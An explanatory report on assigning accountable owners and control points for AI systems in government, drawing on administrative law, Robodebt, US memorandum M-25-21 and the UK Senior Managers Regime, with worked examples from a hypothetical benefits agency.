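# Assigning accountable owners and control points for AI systems

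## What it means to make someone accountable for an AI system

Accountability for an AI system means that a particular person or organisation has to explain what the system did, and why they used it as they did, to someone who can question them and act on the answer. Governments, companies and professional bodies have promised it many times over the past decade, usually in a list of AI principles alongside transparency, fairness and human oversight. These lists state accountability as an aim, but normally leave whoever adopts them to make the decisions about people, deadlines, powers and money that turn it into something an outsider can check. Two older fields, administrative law and risk management, have long experience with such decisions. Administrative law governs how public bodies decide about individuals and how those individuals can contest the result. The experience in risk management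 comes above all from banks, where regulators expect managers to answer for the models and business areas under them.

### The gap between principles and practice

Many AI guidelines set out principles, but few include ways to enforce them. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reviewed more than 160 sets of guidelines collected by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch and found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents. It classed 96% as normative, meaning that they prescribe what people ought to do, and found practical implementations in 2%. About 98% created no legal obligation.

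Nearly two thirds of those 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, so the counts mostly describe early documents, and legislators have been active since. But the complaint persists. *Responsible AI* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) reviewed 88 studies and describes a persistent "principles-to-practices gap", in which principles stay abstract while organisations need operational guidance. Longer documents don't necessarily close this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers of advanced AI against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. For steps as large as pausing development, most of the companies used phrases like "may consider", and the researchers could not tell who had the final decision or a veto.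 The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may well do more than that, but outsiders can hold it only to what it wrote.

Even the principle of accountability tends not to lead to a named person being responsible for an AI system, though it is the one principle that should. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, from an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, says that "AI actors" should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems, according to their roles and the context. An international body could hardly name individuals, so each organisation that adopts the principle has to name its own, and it may never do so.

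The Australian National Audit Office reported in February 2025 that accountability for individual AI models and systems at the Australian Taxation Office was not always clear. Australia's AI ethics principles call for the people responsible for each phase of a system's life to be identifiable and accountable, and the tax office had committed itself to ethical and lawful AI. It had 43 AI models of its own in production, mainly to help staff judge the risk that taxpayers' claims broke the rules. None made a fully automated decision, though seven automatically selected cases for compliance action. The office's own data ethics framework required an assessment of each model, but 74% had no completed assessment. In November 2021 the office had set up an ethics panel to which staff could take difficult questions, but nobody had convened it by April 2024. The auditors also found no structured, regular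 monitoring of the models in production. These findings do not establish that taxpayers were treated badly, but the auditors worried that the office would struggle to show that it had treated them properly. The office agreed to all seven of their recommendations, including one to define who is accountable for each model and system.

### What accountability consists of

Part of the difficulty is that "accountability" is a vague word. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared it to a dustbin full of good intentions. He wanted to establish whether European Union officials were accountable to anyone, so he needed a definition that an arrangement could fail to meet. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

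The forum is the body to which the accountable person must explain themselves, such as a board, a regulator, a court or a parliament. Bovens denied that transparency amounts to accountability because the forum has to be a specific body. An agency that publishes its model's error rate on a website is transparent, but it isn't accountable unless a particular body can call someone in to explain the rate. Most public bodies face several forums at once, and these apply different tests. A court asks whether a decision was lawful, while an auditor may ask whether it was worth the money. An official can satisfy one and fail the other, so it matters which forum an accountability arrangement is designed for.

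Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some held that reporting, justifying and debating were enough. Bovens sided with those who included consequences, because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. But he preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone and are still very effective at getting people reparation. Many audit offices also cannot enforce their recommendations and depend on parliament to put pressure on the minister. On this view, a forum without powers of its own can still hold someone to account if others who have powers take notice of its findings.

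Accountability differs from responsibility for a task and from legal liability. A hypothetical benefits agency illustrates the differences. Its model screens 400,000 claims a year for signs of overpayment and flags 12,000 of them, or 48 each working day and 240 a week. The average alleged debt is $1,500. The agency knows that some flags will be wrong and tolerates a wrong-flag rate of 5%.

A caseworker who misreads a flagged file is responsible for the mistake, because checking the file was the caseworker's job. The agency may be liable for it, if a court orders it to pay. The accountable person is the one who has to explain to the agency's board or a parliamentary committee why the agency kept using a model that produced such files, even if that person never opened one. The agency could lose in court and pay damages without anyone giving that explanation.

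The OECD makes a similar distinction. It ties responsibility to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and liability to adverse legal implications. But it defines accountability more loosely than Bovens does, as an expectation that guides conduct, allows people to explain their reasons and, after a bad outcome, implies action to do better. It mentions audits "where justified" but does not require a forum, so there may be nobody who can find the explanation inadequate.

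### Why AI makes the assignment hard

A forum that wants an explanation has to know whom to ask. In large organisations this is often unclear, because a policy passes through committees and many people before it reaches the public. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens added that people often leave before their decisions take effect, or before it becomes obvious that they were bad, so an organisation's conduct becomes a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

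An AI system increases the number of people who shape a decision. In the benefits agency, one team decided what counts as an overpayment, and another chose the past cases from which the model learned. Engineers, perhaps at another company, built the model. A manager set the score above which a claim is flagged, and a caseworker signed the letter to the claimant. Each of them can reasonably defend their own work, and blame easily falls on the caseworker, who handled the file last.

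In 1996 Nissenbaum listed the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisited all four for machine learning. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the other three: developers dismiss errors because all software has bugs, people blame the computer as though it were a moral actor, and software companies use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for products they own. Corrêa and colleagues found that most documents setting out AI principles place accountability on developers, but some extend it to users and even to algorithms. An algorithm cannot be accountable under Bovens's definition because, although a model may produce an explanation, it would not face a fine, reprimand or dismissal.

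Bovens described four ways in which a forum can cut through the crowd:

- **Corporate:** the forum holds the organisation as a whole to account and does not trouble itself about individuals.
- **Hierarchical:** the highest official answers for everything to the outside world, and deals with subordinates internally.
- **Collective:** the forum may pick any member and hold that person accountable for the whole. Bovens thought this fair only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet that decides together.
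- **Individual:** each person answers for their own actual contribution, as a doctor does before a disciplinary tribunal.

Bovens judged individual accountability the most morally adequate form. For an AI system it is also the most laborious, because the forum must first work out who contributed what, which is hard when many people were involved. Corporate accountability avoids that work, but the people who could have prevented the failure may never have to explain themselves.

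Accountability also becomes harder to assign over time, because AI systems can change after someone has approved them. Under the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the Australian government has adopted, systems vary in their "adaptiveness after deployment". Some continue to learn in use, and a supplier may replace the model inside a product. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate when circumstances change, for instance when parliament rewrites the eligibility rules and new claims no longer resemble those the model was trained on. Whoever signed the original approval can then say, with some justification, that they approved something else. If the agency bought the model, the supplier may hold the records needed to settle the matter.

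### Owners and control points

The usual remedy is to name an *accountable owner* in advance, a person who must answer for an AI system's use and results and has the power to change or stop it.

Naming one person borrows from the hierarchical approach, in which the forum knows whom to call and can start asking questions before anyone has traced every contribution. Bovens recognised that punishing the person at the top for what others did often seems disproportionate. Giving the owner the power to change or stop the system partly answers this objection, because the owner is then accountable for their own decision to let it run. An owner without that power is merely someone to blame. Even an owner who has it may have had no way of knowing about a fault, so a fair forum will still look at individual contributions before it punishes anyone.

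Version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) requires Australian federal agencies to designate an accountable owner for each AI use within its scope and to keep a register of these owners (section *Strategy and oversight*). This version took effect on 15 December 2025, and agencies have twelve months from that date to designate the owners.

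Naming an owner is of limited use if that person learns of problems only after the damage is done. Bovens treated accountability as retrospective, meaning that the actor explains conduct that has already happened. Accountability also influences conduct beforehand, because people who expect awkward questions adjust what they do. But orders, rules and vetoes that direct conduct in advance belong to the wider category of control, and most of them don't require anyone to explain their conduct to a forum. An AI system needs some of these as well. A *control point* is a fixed step at which a named person or an automatic check can approve, change, delay or stop what a system does. In the benefits agency, examples would be a caseworker's review before a letter goes out and a program that holds back the day's letters when the number of flags jumps.

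Control points and owners depend on each other. The Australian tax office's ethics panel existed for more than two years without meeting. Perhaps no hard case came up, or perhaps nobody was responsible for bringing one. An owner accountable for the panel's use would at least have had to find out why it hadn't met.

### The four questions

Anyone who wants to turn an AI principle into a working arrangement has to settle four questions:

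1. Who answers for it?
2. When must someone step in?
3. How can the organisation undo a decision?
4. What follows failure?

The questions about who answers for the system and what follows a failure come from Bovens's definition of accountability, which includes an actor, a forum and consequences. The questions about stepping in and undoing what the system did concern control. They matter most to the person affected, who would rather the agency catch a mistake than explain it well.

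If the benefits agency announces, "We ensure human oversight of our AI systems," a claimant, an auditor or a judge cannot tell what that oversight involves. The announcement would be true if caseworkers read all 48 flagged files every day and could throw any of them out. It would also be true if a manager glanced at a chart once a month, or if nobody looked at anything but an engineer could switch the model off when someone called.

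They also cannot tell who answers for the model. "We" could mean the head of debt recovery, the data team or the caseworkers, and the sentence mentions no board, regulator or committee that any of them must report to.

Someone has to measure how often the model wrongly flags people, and there has to be a rate at which someone else must step in, but the promise of oversight includes neither requirement. At the tolerated rate of 5%, the model wrongly flags 600 people a year, or about 12 a week. At the average debt, those flags amount to $900,000 a year that people do not owe. If a change in the benefit rules pushed the rate to 10%, wrong flags would rise to 24 a week. That is an increase from two or three each working day to about five, which caseworkers who divide the files among themselves could easily miss.

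If an agency has already taken $1,500 out of a claimant's payments because of a model's flag, deleting the flag does not return the money or make up for the rent the claimant missed in the meantime. A claimant who wants the decision undone would need to know whether the agency can halt recovery while it reviews the case, how soon it repays, and whether it searches for other people whom the model flagged for the same bad reason.

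If the rate stays at 10% for a full year, the agency will have falsely accused 1,200 people, twice as many as it said it would tolerate. The announcement doesn't require it to report this, compensate anyone or ask the person in charge for an explanation, and it can publish the same sentence again the following year.

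## Listing the decisions and checking who may lawfully make them

Turning principles into duties starts with a list of decisions, because nobody can check a promise of human oversight without knowing which decisions it covers. The organisation records each decision that its system makes or influences, finds the legal power behind it, and rates how badly a mistake could hurt someone. It writes the duties last, because otherwise it could end up carefully supervising a decision that it had no power to make. For example, Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts between 2015 and 2019 that the law did not support, and clearer letters or quicker appeals would not have made them lawful.

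### The decision list

The benefits agency's list has to include choices that no claimant gets a letter about, such as the score above which the model flags a claim. Staff might overlook this choice because the model only flags claims and a caseworker decides whether there is a debt. But the flags determine whose files caseworkers open. The current score flags 12,000 of 400,000 claims, and if a manager lowers it, thousands more people may have to account for their income.

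Memorandum M-25-21, the US government's main policy on its own use of AI, is similarly broad about where risk comes from. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the copy of the memorandum in the AGORA policy database, covers AI that "merely informs" a decision. It also covers decisions that people cannot readily detect, such as when an application "silently declines to take an action". For example, a program at the benefits agency might discard a claimant's uploaded payslip because it cannot read the file.

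Australian federal agencies can start their list of decisions from their registers of AI uses, which they must share with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. But "overpayment detection" would probably be a single entry there, and for the benefits agency that entry includes at least seven decisions.

| Decision | Who or what makes it | Legal question | Impact of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
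| Set the score that triggers a flag | A manager | Who may set the policy for choosing claims to review? | Moderate for each person, but it affects thousands |
| Flag a claim | The model | May the agency use this data for this purpose? | Low if a caseworker reads the file properly |
| Find that an overpayment happened | A caseworker | What evidence does the statute require? | High: a false accusation |
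| Calculate the amount | Software, which the caseworker checks | How does the statute define income, and over what period? | High: $1,500 on average |
| Send the debt letter | Letter software | Has anyone with authority reached the conclusion in the letter? | High: people pay or borrow because of it |
| Deduct the debt from future payments | The payment system | May deductions start before an appeal ends? | High: the claimant may miss rent |
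| Refuse to waive a debt | A senior official | May anyone else refuse, and may a program? | High for a claimant in hardship |

The ratings depend on one another. A wrong flag does a claimant little harm if the caseworker reads the file and closes it, but it costs the claimant $1,500 if the caseworker trusts the model. Canada's federal government uses a formal scale with four impact levels for this step, but even a rough rating helps an agency decide where to focus its effort.

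### Finding the legal power

A company may generally do anything the law does not forbid, but a public body that wants to take money from someone must identify a law that allows it. That law usually gives the power to a particular office-holder, often a minister, but no minister could read 12,000 files.

English courts dealt with this problem in 1943, in a case about the wartime requisition of a factory owned by a company called Carltona. Under the resulting Carltona principle, officials can exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name. The court reasoned that a minister's functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them" (quoted in a seminar by the barristers at FTB Chambers, 2020). The minister remains responsible to parliament for what the officials do.

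A statute can override the principle by requiring the minister to act personally. Australian migration law, for example, let a minister replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant. Officials screened the requests and did not send the minister the two at issue in *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023), according to the legal blog Administrative Law Matters. The High Court of Australia ruled against the department. According to *When Ministerial Decisions Must Be Made Personally* (Isdale, 2023), the officials had been making decisions that the statute reserved for the minister. A model that ranked the same requests and sent the minister only the most promising would presumably face the same objection, however good its rankings were.

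It is less clear whether a minister's authority can pass to software at all. In the 2025 lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned officials against assuming that the Carltona principle extends to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to a machine. Sales saw little difficulty where an official actively decides each case and uses AI as an aid. Where no human takes part in individual cases, the public body has to ask whether it has the power to decide them this way.

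Until a court or a legislature settles whether software can lawfully decide on a minister's behalf, an agency that lets it take final decisions runs a legal risk with every one of them. The argument for allowing it is that the Carltona court was concerned about the volume of decisions, and an agency with 400,000 claims to screen has the same problem. If a minister can answer for thousands of officials they have never met, perhaps they can answer for a program too. One difference is that a minister can ask an official to explain a decision and discipline them if the explanation is bad.

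It can be unclear whether a decision has been made, as the case of the Australian taxpayer Joseph Pintarich shows. In November 2014 he owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive. An officer typed some details into a template, and software produced a letter that went out without the officer reading it. The letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and it refused to waive more than a very small part of the interest.

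In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They accepted that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but held that a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so Pintarich had no decision to rely on. The High Court refused permission to appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

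Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" because technology has changed how organisations make decisions. He also argued that letting an agency disown an official letter by pointing to what its officer had privately thought would undermine administrative law. The majority thought such cases would not arise very often. Kerr doubted that because agencies rely so much on automation, and his prediction seems better.

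Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, took the case as a sign that traditional doctrines may no longer fit. But the ruling was about one power in one tax statute, and the majority allowed that their general account of a decision might not suit every issue, so it does not follow that every automated letter is void. Some statutes avoid the problem by explicitly providing for computer programs to make decisions that stand as the agency's own. Kerr pointed to Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example.

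An agency without such a statute can protect itself and its claimants with little extra work by having a caseworker record the conclusion, the evidence and the legal power before the software produces a letter, and then read the letter. It also helps if staff know what powers they have. The officer in Pintarich's case believed waivers above A$75,000 needed a more senior official's approval, but he had the authority to waive the whole amount himself.

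### Using discretion and weighing the right facts

Many statutes leave officials a choice, such as whether to waive a debt because of hardship. Officials with this discretion must use it. Courts say that officials "fetter" their discretion when they apply a fixed rule and refuse to consider whether a case is an exception. An agency may have a policy as long as it is still willing to listen. The lawyers Maxwell and Tomlinson point out that the same concern would seem to apply whether the policy is in a document or an algorithm.

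Sales suggested that where a statute gives someone discretion, it may be unlawful to use a system that this person does not oversee at all. AI might have to remain an aid, for instance by flagging cases for a human to examine more closely, as the benefits agency's model is meant to do. To show that the oversight is real, the human must have the authority and competence to change the result and must have considered all the relevant data. A caseworker who approves whatever the model flags has handed over the decision, even if the organisation chart names the caseworker as the decision-maker.

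Consistency still matters, and officials can struggle to achieve it because they have whims and bad days and cannot compare each benefit claim with every earlier one. Courts have grown more willing to accept a policy that officials apply consistently, with exceptions for unusual cases, and British courts sometimes give people a right to have the state follow its own published policy. A program that waives debts under a fixed rule could therefore be lawful and fairer than a tired official, as long as someone with authority reviews the cases the rule does not fit.

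Decision-makers must also consider the facts that the statute makes relevant and ignore those it excludes. A model uses only the facts in its inputs. Sales proposed that courts ask whether the inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, and how much weight facts outside the algorithm deserve. Courts should also consider how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction. An agency can also err by using an output for a purpose it wasn't designed to support. In the benefits agency, a flag means that a claim resembles past overpayments. That resemblance is a good reason to open the file, but it isn't evidence that the claimant owes $1,500.

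American law has its own limits on handing over power, and Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs*, applied them to a newer problem, which is how much of the work of governing AI people should give to AI systems. Congress faces something similar with its agencies, Caputo argued, because they know more than Congress does and may drift from the purpose it gave them. American law responds in several ways:

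- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.
- It must be extremely explicit when it delegates questions of major importance.
- Agencies must give the true reasons for what they did, and courts can check that they considered the evidence.
- People whom a rule would affect get a chance to comment on it first.

A court can enforce most of this without knowing whether the agency was right. Caputo thought people who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning could use the same method. For example, an AI system might research when a developer's models need a full safety evaluation and propose a threshold, which an accountable person would then accept or reject.

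The analogy looks weakest on the requirement to give true reasons. A court can compare an agency's stated reasons with its files, but a model's written explanation may not describe what produced its output, and there may be no file to compare it with. Caputo hoped that research into models' internal workings could eventually give people more insight into AI systems than they have into human officials, but called the analysis preliminary and did not test any of it.

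The "intelligible principle" is easier to apply to AI systems. "Reduce overpayments" would be a poor instruction to build a model on. A better one would be "Flag claims where reported income differs from the employer's records for the same fortnight", because it gives the caseworker a specific discrepancy to check.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover social security overpayments, used annual income figures to calculate debts, although benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. It involved no machine learning. The government compared the income people had reported with annual figures from the tax office and asked them to explain any mismatch. If they didn't reply, or could no longer find payslips from years earlier, the system spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

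Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the second half. They truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads their A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 each, so they seem to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight for six months. The method gives the right answer for anyone with a steady wage, but people who move on and off benefits often don't have one.

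The law required officials to work out what a person had earned in each fortnight they received benefits. Average earnings usually cannot establish that, so in many cases the government had no legal basis for the debt. It had also in effect shifted the burden of proof by requiring people to disprove debts it had not established.

Lawyers noticed before the scheme began. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced what happened to their warning and to later ones:

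- **2014:** Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.
- **2015:** A briefing to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, indicated that the law might need to change. The proposal that went to cabinet left out averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the findings against him.
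- **2017:** The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme after a public outcry. The Commission found that officials had misled the investigation about the legal position. The Ombudsman's report criticised how the scheme treated people but did not settle whether it was lawful.
- **2017:** Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other claimants had little chance of learning about the ruling.
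- **2018:** An outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department never had the draft finalised.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after claimants took it to the Federal Court and its own Solicitor-General gave unfavourable advice. The warnings had reached people who could have acted or told someone more senior, but no rule required them to do either or to record why they hadn't. Nothing suspended the scheme while its legality was in doubt, so every month of delay produced more debts.

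When the Federal Court approved a first class action settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. It had collected roughly A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), some people went hungry or fell deep into debt, and some died by suicide. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. It also wanted independent experts to be able to examine the rules and algorithms.

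The 2021 settlement added A$112 million to the refunds, but the judge who approved it did not have the information that the Royal Commission later uncovered. Lawyers for the claimants went back to court, and in June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved an additional settlement of A$548.5 million, the largest from a class action in Australian history. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

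Parliament then had to keep people from losing benefits because of the compensation. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government planned to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. A bill to do so passed in September 2026, according to the parliamentary tracking page OPAX, in *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). One dispute remained. The class action's funder had gone to the appeals court in August over its own payout, as Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

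### Rating impact and writing duties: M-25-21

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, took the remaining steps, rating impact and writing duties, for almost the whole US federal government in memorandum M-25-21. It issued the memorandum in April 2025 to replace one from the previous administration. The approach changed less than the change of administration might suggest, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, though OMB removed some entries from the list of high-impact uses, including one on election infrastructure.

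AI is "high-impact" under the memorandum when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on a person's access to housing, credit, employment or government services. OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding whether someone remains eligible for benefits and detecting fraudulent use of government services. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule them at any time.

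An agency that uses high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions. If the agency cannot see the supplier's code or data, it has to find another method, such as querying the service and studying the results.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the data, the costs and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk signs it.
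3. Monitor the system for harm and for changes in the AI or its surroundings.
4. Train the people who operate it, and assess them periodically.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they say.

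The impact assessment best shows how a principle becomes a duty, because an auditor can ask to see the document, the reviewer's comments and the signature. The duty to offer appeals is looser, since the agency can decide when an appeal is "appropriate".

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice for a specific application after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, or state publicly that it has none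 in force.

M-25-21 was still the governing policy in October 2026. In December 2025, OMB supplemented it with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which concerns contracts for language models and lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. Agencies' interpretations of M-25-21 have led to bigger changes than the supplement has.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. It reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for it. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quoted Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an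 advocacy group, who objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still be exempt from the minimum practices. The office's reasoning is sound if officials do review independently. But an agency would need testing and monitoring to know whether they do, and neither is required once it has decided that the use is not high-impact. The benefits agency could make the same argument about its caseworkers and end up with no duties.

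The Department of Homeland Security went further with a directive that took effect in September 2026. Its chief AI officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) quoted a critic, Tom Bowman, as saying that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's conditions should still apply when the officer waives one of the seven practices. But M-25-21's publication rule covers only those practices, so it may not require the department to disclose that it had waived its own ban on improper mass surveillance.

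Another gap in M-25-21 is that its definition of AI leaves out systems that follow only rules written by humans. Robodebt used such a rule when it divided a year's income by 26, so an American version would probably need no impact assessment, monitoring or appeal under the memorandum. An agency that wants to avoid the same failure should list every automated decision, whether or not anyone calls the software AI.

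### Duties for the benefits agency

Once the agency has settled the decisions, powers and ratings, it can write its duties. Each duty needs an owner, a triggering event, and a record that someone outside the team can inspect. Agencies have to specify the record because they may not otherwise keep one. For example, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record under US law. Whether a record is created depends on what the agency does with the output, such as whether it relies on the output in a decision.

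The table turns three of the agency's principles into duties. The trigger, 24 wrong flags in a week, is twice the number the agency tolerates and is only a starting point.

| Principle | Duty | Owner | Trigger | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Tell the claimant that a model flagged the claim, which income figures and legal provision the agency relied on, and how to dispute the debt | Head of debt recovery | A caseworker concludes that the claimant owes money | A copy of the letter, with the name of the caseworker who read it |
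| Human oversight | Have a caseworker examine the evidence and reach a conclusion before software produces a letter | Head of debt recovery | Every flag, about 48 each working day | The caseworker's name, the evidence, the conclusion and the time |
| Human oversight | Find out why the model is making more mistakes, and decide whether to keep using it | Head of debt recovery | Caseworkers find 24 wrong flags in one week | The weekly count, the cause, and the owner's signed decision |
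| Redress | Pause recovery, have a different official review the case, and repay anything the agency wrongly took | Head of appeals | A claimant disputes a debt, or staff discover an error themselves | The dates of the dispute and the decision, the reasons, and the amount repaid |

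## Naming the accountable owner

The benefits agency has given three of its four duties to the head of debt recovery. So far it has specified only the job title, and whoever holds the job may lack the power, information or time to carry out the duties. British financial regulators have dealt with this problem since 2016, when the UK began holding named senior managers accountable for each part of a bank. The Australian government has lighter rules for its own use of AI.

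### What an owner needs

The head of debt recovery is the best candidate to own the model, because they run the work it supports and can change how the agency does it. The chief executive could stop the model, but would probably be among the last to hear that it was flagging the wrong people. A caseworkers' team leader might notice within days but could do little about it. The head of data could switch the model off, but has no say over how the agency would look for overpayments without it.

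The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has a similar rule. Under its *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), whoever holds a senior role should be the most senior person responsible for that area of the firm. If the head of an equities desk reports to a head of wholesale banking, only the head of wholesale banking can hold the role. That makes sense, since the head of wholesale banking can overrule the head of equities.

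The person who runs the work may have targets that conflict with their role as accountable owner. For example, a head of debt recovery with a target for money recovered has a reason to keep a model that flags too many people. The agency can limit this conflict by sending the weekly count of wrong flags to its board as well as to the owner, and by having independent reviewers check the owner's decisions.

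The owner needs control over both the budget and the model's use. If the head of debt recovery can suspend the model but cannot pay for caseworkers to select claims by hand, suspending it would mean the agency stopped looking for overpayments. Most managers would hesitate to do that over a few dozen wrongly flagged claims.

The owner has to receive information in time to act on it. If the wrong-flag rate doubled to 10% at the start of a quarter and the owner saw only quarterly reports, the model would have wrongly flagged 312 people, instead of the tolerated 156, before the owner found out. The owner also has to understand the figures. They should know what a flag means, which facts the model doesn't have, and what would make it less accurate, but they don't need to be able to build the model.

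The time an owner needs to oversee a system is easy to overlook, because adding a name to a register takes almost no effort. An official who owned all 43 of the Australian Taxation Office's models and spent an hour a week on each would have no time for other work.

Owners also take holidays, fall ill and resign, so they need a deputy who has their full powers from the first day of any absence. A British bank must notify the PRA if a manager will be on leave for 12 weeks or more and the bank is keeping the job open, and someone else can perform the role in the meantime. That period may be reasonable for a bank's management structure, but the benefits agency's model flags 2,880 people in 12 weeks, with alleged debts of about $4.3 million.

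When an owner leaves for good, the successor needs a handover record that lists the model's known faults, any changes under way and every unresolved warning. During Robodebt, for example, the 2018 legal advice that averaging was unlawful stayed a draft. That advice would have been harder to forget or ignore if each outgoing official had been required to list it as unresolved and each successor had been required to sign for it.

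An auditor can check most of this by asking whether the owner could stop the system today. The auditor can ask whom the owner would call, whether that person would act on the owner's word alone, and what would happen to tomorrow's 48 claims. If the owner says they would raise the matter at the next steering committee, the power to stop the system belongs to the committee. This test does not show whether the owner would know when to stop the system, which depends on the information they get and how well they understand it.

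### The UK Senior Managers Regime

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis had damaged confidence in financial regulation. Two regulators run it. The PRA oversees the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The certification part covers less senior staff who could do serious harm. The part for senior managers has three main elements.

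The regulators begin with a list of senior management functions, which for banks includes the chief executive, the chief finance and chief risk officers, the heads of internal audit and of large business areas, and the head of operations and technology. The regulators normally have to approve each person before they take the role. They expect to approve individuals, so a bank cannot nominate a company. The law firm TLT notes that one or more of these managers must have overall responsibility for each of the bank's activities, business areas and management functions. This is meant to ensure that a senior manager answers for every area of the bank.

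Each manager then has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what they answer for. The bank also keeps a map of how all the managers' responsibilities fit together. After a failure, the regulator can look up whom to question.

Managers have a "duty of responsibility". If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager in charge of that area for not taking the steps they could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. An early version of the duty would have made managers prove that they took reasonable steps. Parliament dropped this, so the regulator has to prove that they didn't. But the PRA may still ask a manager to demonstrate what they did, which will be hard without records.

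The PRA's case against Hunter at Wyelands Bank is an example of a failure to take reasonable steps. Hunter had at various times been the bank's chief executive, chief risk officer and chief finance officer. According to the law firm Linklaters, the bank exceeded limits on how much risk it could concentrate in connected parties because it had failed to identify the connections. The PRA found that Hunter had fallen short on skill and care, effective controls and compliance with the rules. The owner of an AI system could face similar criticism if a check failed to catch a problem it should have caught.

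### Reasonable steps when the tool is AI

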